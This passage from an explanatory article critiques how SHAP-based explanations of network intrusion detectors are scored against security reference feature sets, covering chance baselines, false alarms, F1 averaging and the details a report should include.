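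The scores also exclude false alarms, even though an analyst would see an explanation with each of them. According to Arreche and colleagues, 84.4% of the records in the full dataset are harmless and 0.16% are web attacks. If a detector mistook 1% of the harmless records for web attacks, false web-attack alerts would outnumber real ones by more than five to one. The published averages would then apply to fewer than one in six of the web-attack explanations the analyst sees.

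Scoring the false alarms separately would be worthwhile. If their explanations matched the reference sets much less often than those of real attacks, an analyst could treat a low score as a reason to check the alert. If they matched equally well, a match would be no reason to trust the alert.

### The F1 column

The F1 values in the table fit the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall, not the mean of F1 scores that the paper defines. For the deep network at k = 5, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.30 × 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.225, and the table has 0.23.

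Within one attack type, it makes no difference whether F1 is calculated before or after averaging, because k and r are the same for every record. The order can matter when the evaluator averages across attack types whose reference sets differ in size. The mean of the F1 scores is never higher than the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, so if the printed values differ from those given by the paper's own definition, they are too high. The gap may be small. For example, if SHAP's top five features include three of four reference features for port scans and one of ten for denial of service, the mean F1 is 0.40 and the harmonic mean of the averages is 0.41. Readers would need the scores for each attack type to calculate the actual gap.

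The rise in F1 with k is more likely to mislead readers. The random forest's F1 rises from 0.06 at k = 5 to 0.19 at k = 40. With a reference set of ten features, the chance level rises from 0.09 to 0.21 over the same range, so the random forest would still score below chance. Alquliti and colleagues suggest using the F1 curve to choose how many features to show analysts. Anyone who does this should first subtract the chance level, because the curve will otherwise favour long lists.

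### What the scores show about the detectors

Alquliti and colleagues can conclude that, when SHAP explains the detectors, the deep network's top features match their security-based reference sets better than the other two detectors' top features do. They can also conclude that the random forest's top 20 features match no better than a random selection would. These findings are useful to a team that wants alerts to mention features its analysts recognise. They also say that better alignment can help analysts understand alerts and respond faster, which is plausible, but they did not test this with analysts.

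The scores are weaker evidence of how the detectors reach their decisions. The paper presents the metrics as a way to check whether a detector "highlights the features that matter most for the detection". They can show this only if the detector relies on the features in the reference set, and it may have learned to recognise the attacks in another way. Arreche and colleagues warn that destination port may be a biased feature in CICIDS2017. If every attack of one type in a dataset targets the same port, a detector can recognise the attack by its port alone. A SHAP list that ranked the port first would then be correct, but it would lose precision if the port was not in the reference set.

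Near-duplicate features could also have lowered the random forest's scores. CICIDS2017 includes both the standard deviation of packet length and its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. A decision tree can make the same split with either, so a forest may use one in some trees and the other in the rest. SHAP would then divide the credit between them, which can push both out of the top five.

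The deep network's higher scores are some evidence that it responds to the expected features. SHAP calculates feature scores from the model's outputs and, unlike the lookup table described earlier, has no access to the reference sets, so the simplest explanation for the agreement is that the network uses some of the expected features. But 1.5 hits in a list of five means that the security sources did not suggest the other 3.5 features, and the study doesn't show whether those are shortcuts, valid signs of an attack or errors by SHAP.

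The choice of sources for the reference features also matters. Alquliti and colleagues found no reference features for infiltration and bot attacks, but El-Mahmoud and colleagues used sets of six to eight features for each attack type in a related dataset, including those two. Because teams can disagree about whether any relevant features exist, a score against one team's sets should not be treated as a score against security knowledge in general.

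### What a report should contain

A few more numbers and tests would resolve most of these doubts. The table lists what an evaluator should publish alongside precision, recall and F1, and what Alquliti and colleagues provide.

| What to report | What the study provides | What readers could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features (d) | Not stated, probably 78 | Chance levels |
| List length (k) and sorting rule | Four values of k, but no rule for negative contributions | Which features were in the lists |
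| Reference set size (r) and hits for each class | r for denial of service, and curves for one detector's classes | Highest possible scores, and which classes drive the average |
| Source and contents of each reference set | The source, but not the features | Whether other experts would agree |
| Evidence that the model uses the reference features | None | Whether a low score may be the model's fault |
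| Scores of random lists and of a lookup table | None | How much the explainer adds |
| Rule for empty reference sets | Zeros in the plots, nothing on the averages | What the averages include |
| Order of averaging | A definition that the printed F1 scores do not seem to follow | Whether F1 scores from different papers are comparable |
| Which records were scored, and how many | Correct detections only, no numbers | Whether the detectors had similar tests |
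| At least one intervention test | None | Whether the model responds to the listed features |

For denial of service, the lookup table would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 at k = 5. At k = 40, with 30 other features added to fill the list, it would have a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1. These are the highest possible scores, so the CNN-BiLSTM's average precision of 0.20 at k = 40 is less poor than it looks. An explainer that barely beats a random list may agree with the reference by luck. Even if an explainer matches the lookup table, the evaluator still needs to show that the explainer's lists depend on the model.

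Comparison with random lists is especially important when a paper reports only its best results. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured recall at k = 15 and mostly list the best combination of detector and explainer for each attack type, with recalls from 0.40 to 0.63. Suppose there were 78 features, seven of them in the reference set, and each of 12 combinations drew its own random list and used it for every record. The expected recall would be 0.19 for any one list but 0.44 for the best of the 12. The published scores may well reflect more than luck, but a fair baseline would also select the best of several random lists.

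The evaluator could test whether a detector uses the reference features by shuffling their values across the test records and measuring how far its accuracy falls. If accuracy hardly falls, the detector does not need those features, and a low overlap score is not evidence of a fault in the explainer. The evaluator should then repeat the test with the features in the explainer's lists and, for comparison, with an equal number of random features.

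Shuffling or replacing traffic features can create impossible records, such as one whose longest packet is shorter than its average packet. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that two detectors can behave identically on all valid records and still get different explanations or test results if a method uses even one invalid record. They adapted the explainers to follow the rules of network traffic more closely. For LIME, the adaptation reversed the sign of the correlation between importance and the change in output in 5 of 12 comparisons. A report should therefore state how the test changes features and whether the altered records are valid.

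In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature explanations. They offer it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It asks researchers to report:

- the model, the exact output explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline
- how the explainer represents missing features, how it samples, which mathematical properties it satisfies, and its approximation error and random seeds
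- a check that explanations change when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised
- at least one test of faithfulness and one of stability, along with known weaknesses of the method

This checklist covers the explainer in more detail than the table above. Its randomisation check would also catch an explainer that is just a lookup table, since that returns the same list for an attack type whatever the detector's weights are. But because the checklist is meant for feature explanations in general, it doesn't cover the size or source of a reference set, chance levels, empty sets or averaging. A study could satisfy all ten items and still present a recall of 0.51 at k = 40 as a success when random lists would score equally well. Studies that publish overlap scores therefore need both the checklist and the table.

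The additions can be short. Sarpong and Commey fit all ten items for a credit-risk model into one paragraph. For the loan example in earlier sections, an evaluator could add: "The five features with the largest absolute SHAP values, out of 20, include three of the four named in the bank's credit policy. A random list of five would include one on average, and a lookup table would include all four. Replacing the five features with average values lowers the probability of refusal from 0.90 to 0.35. Replacing five randomly chosen features lowers it to 0.84."
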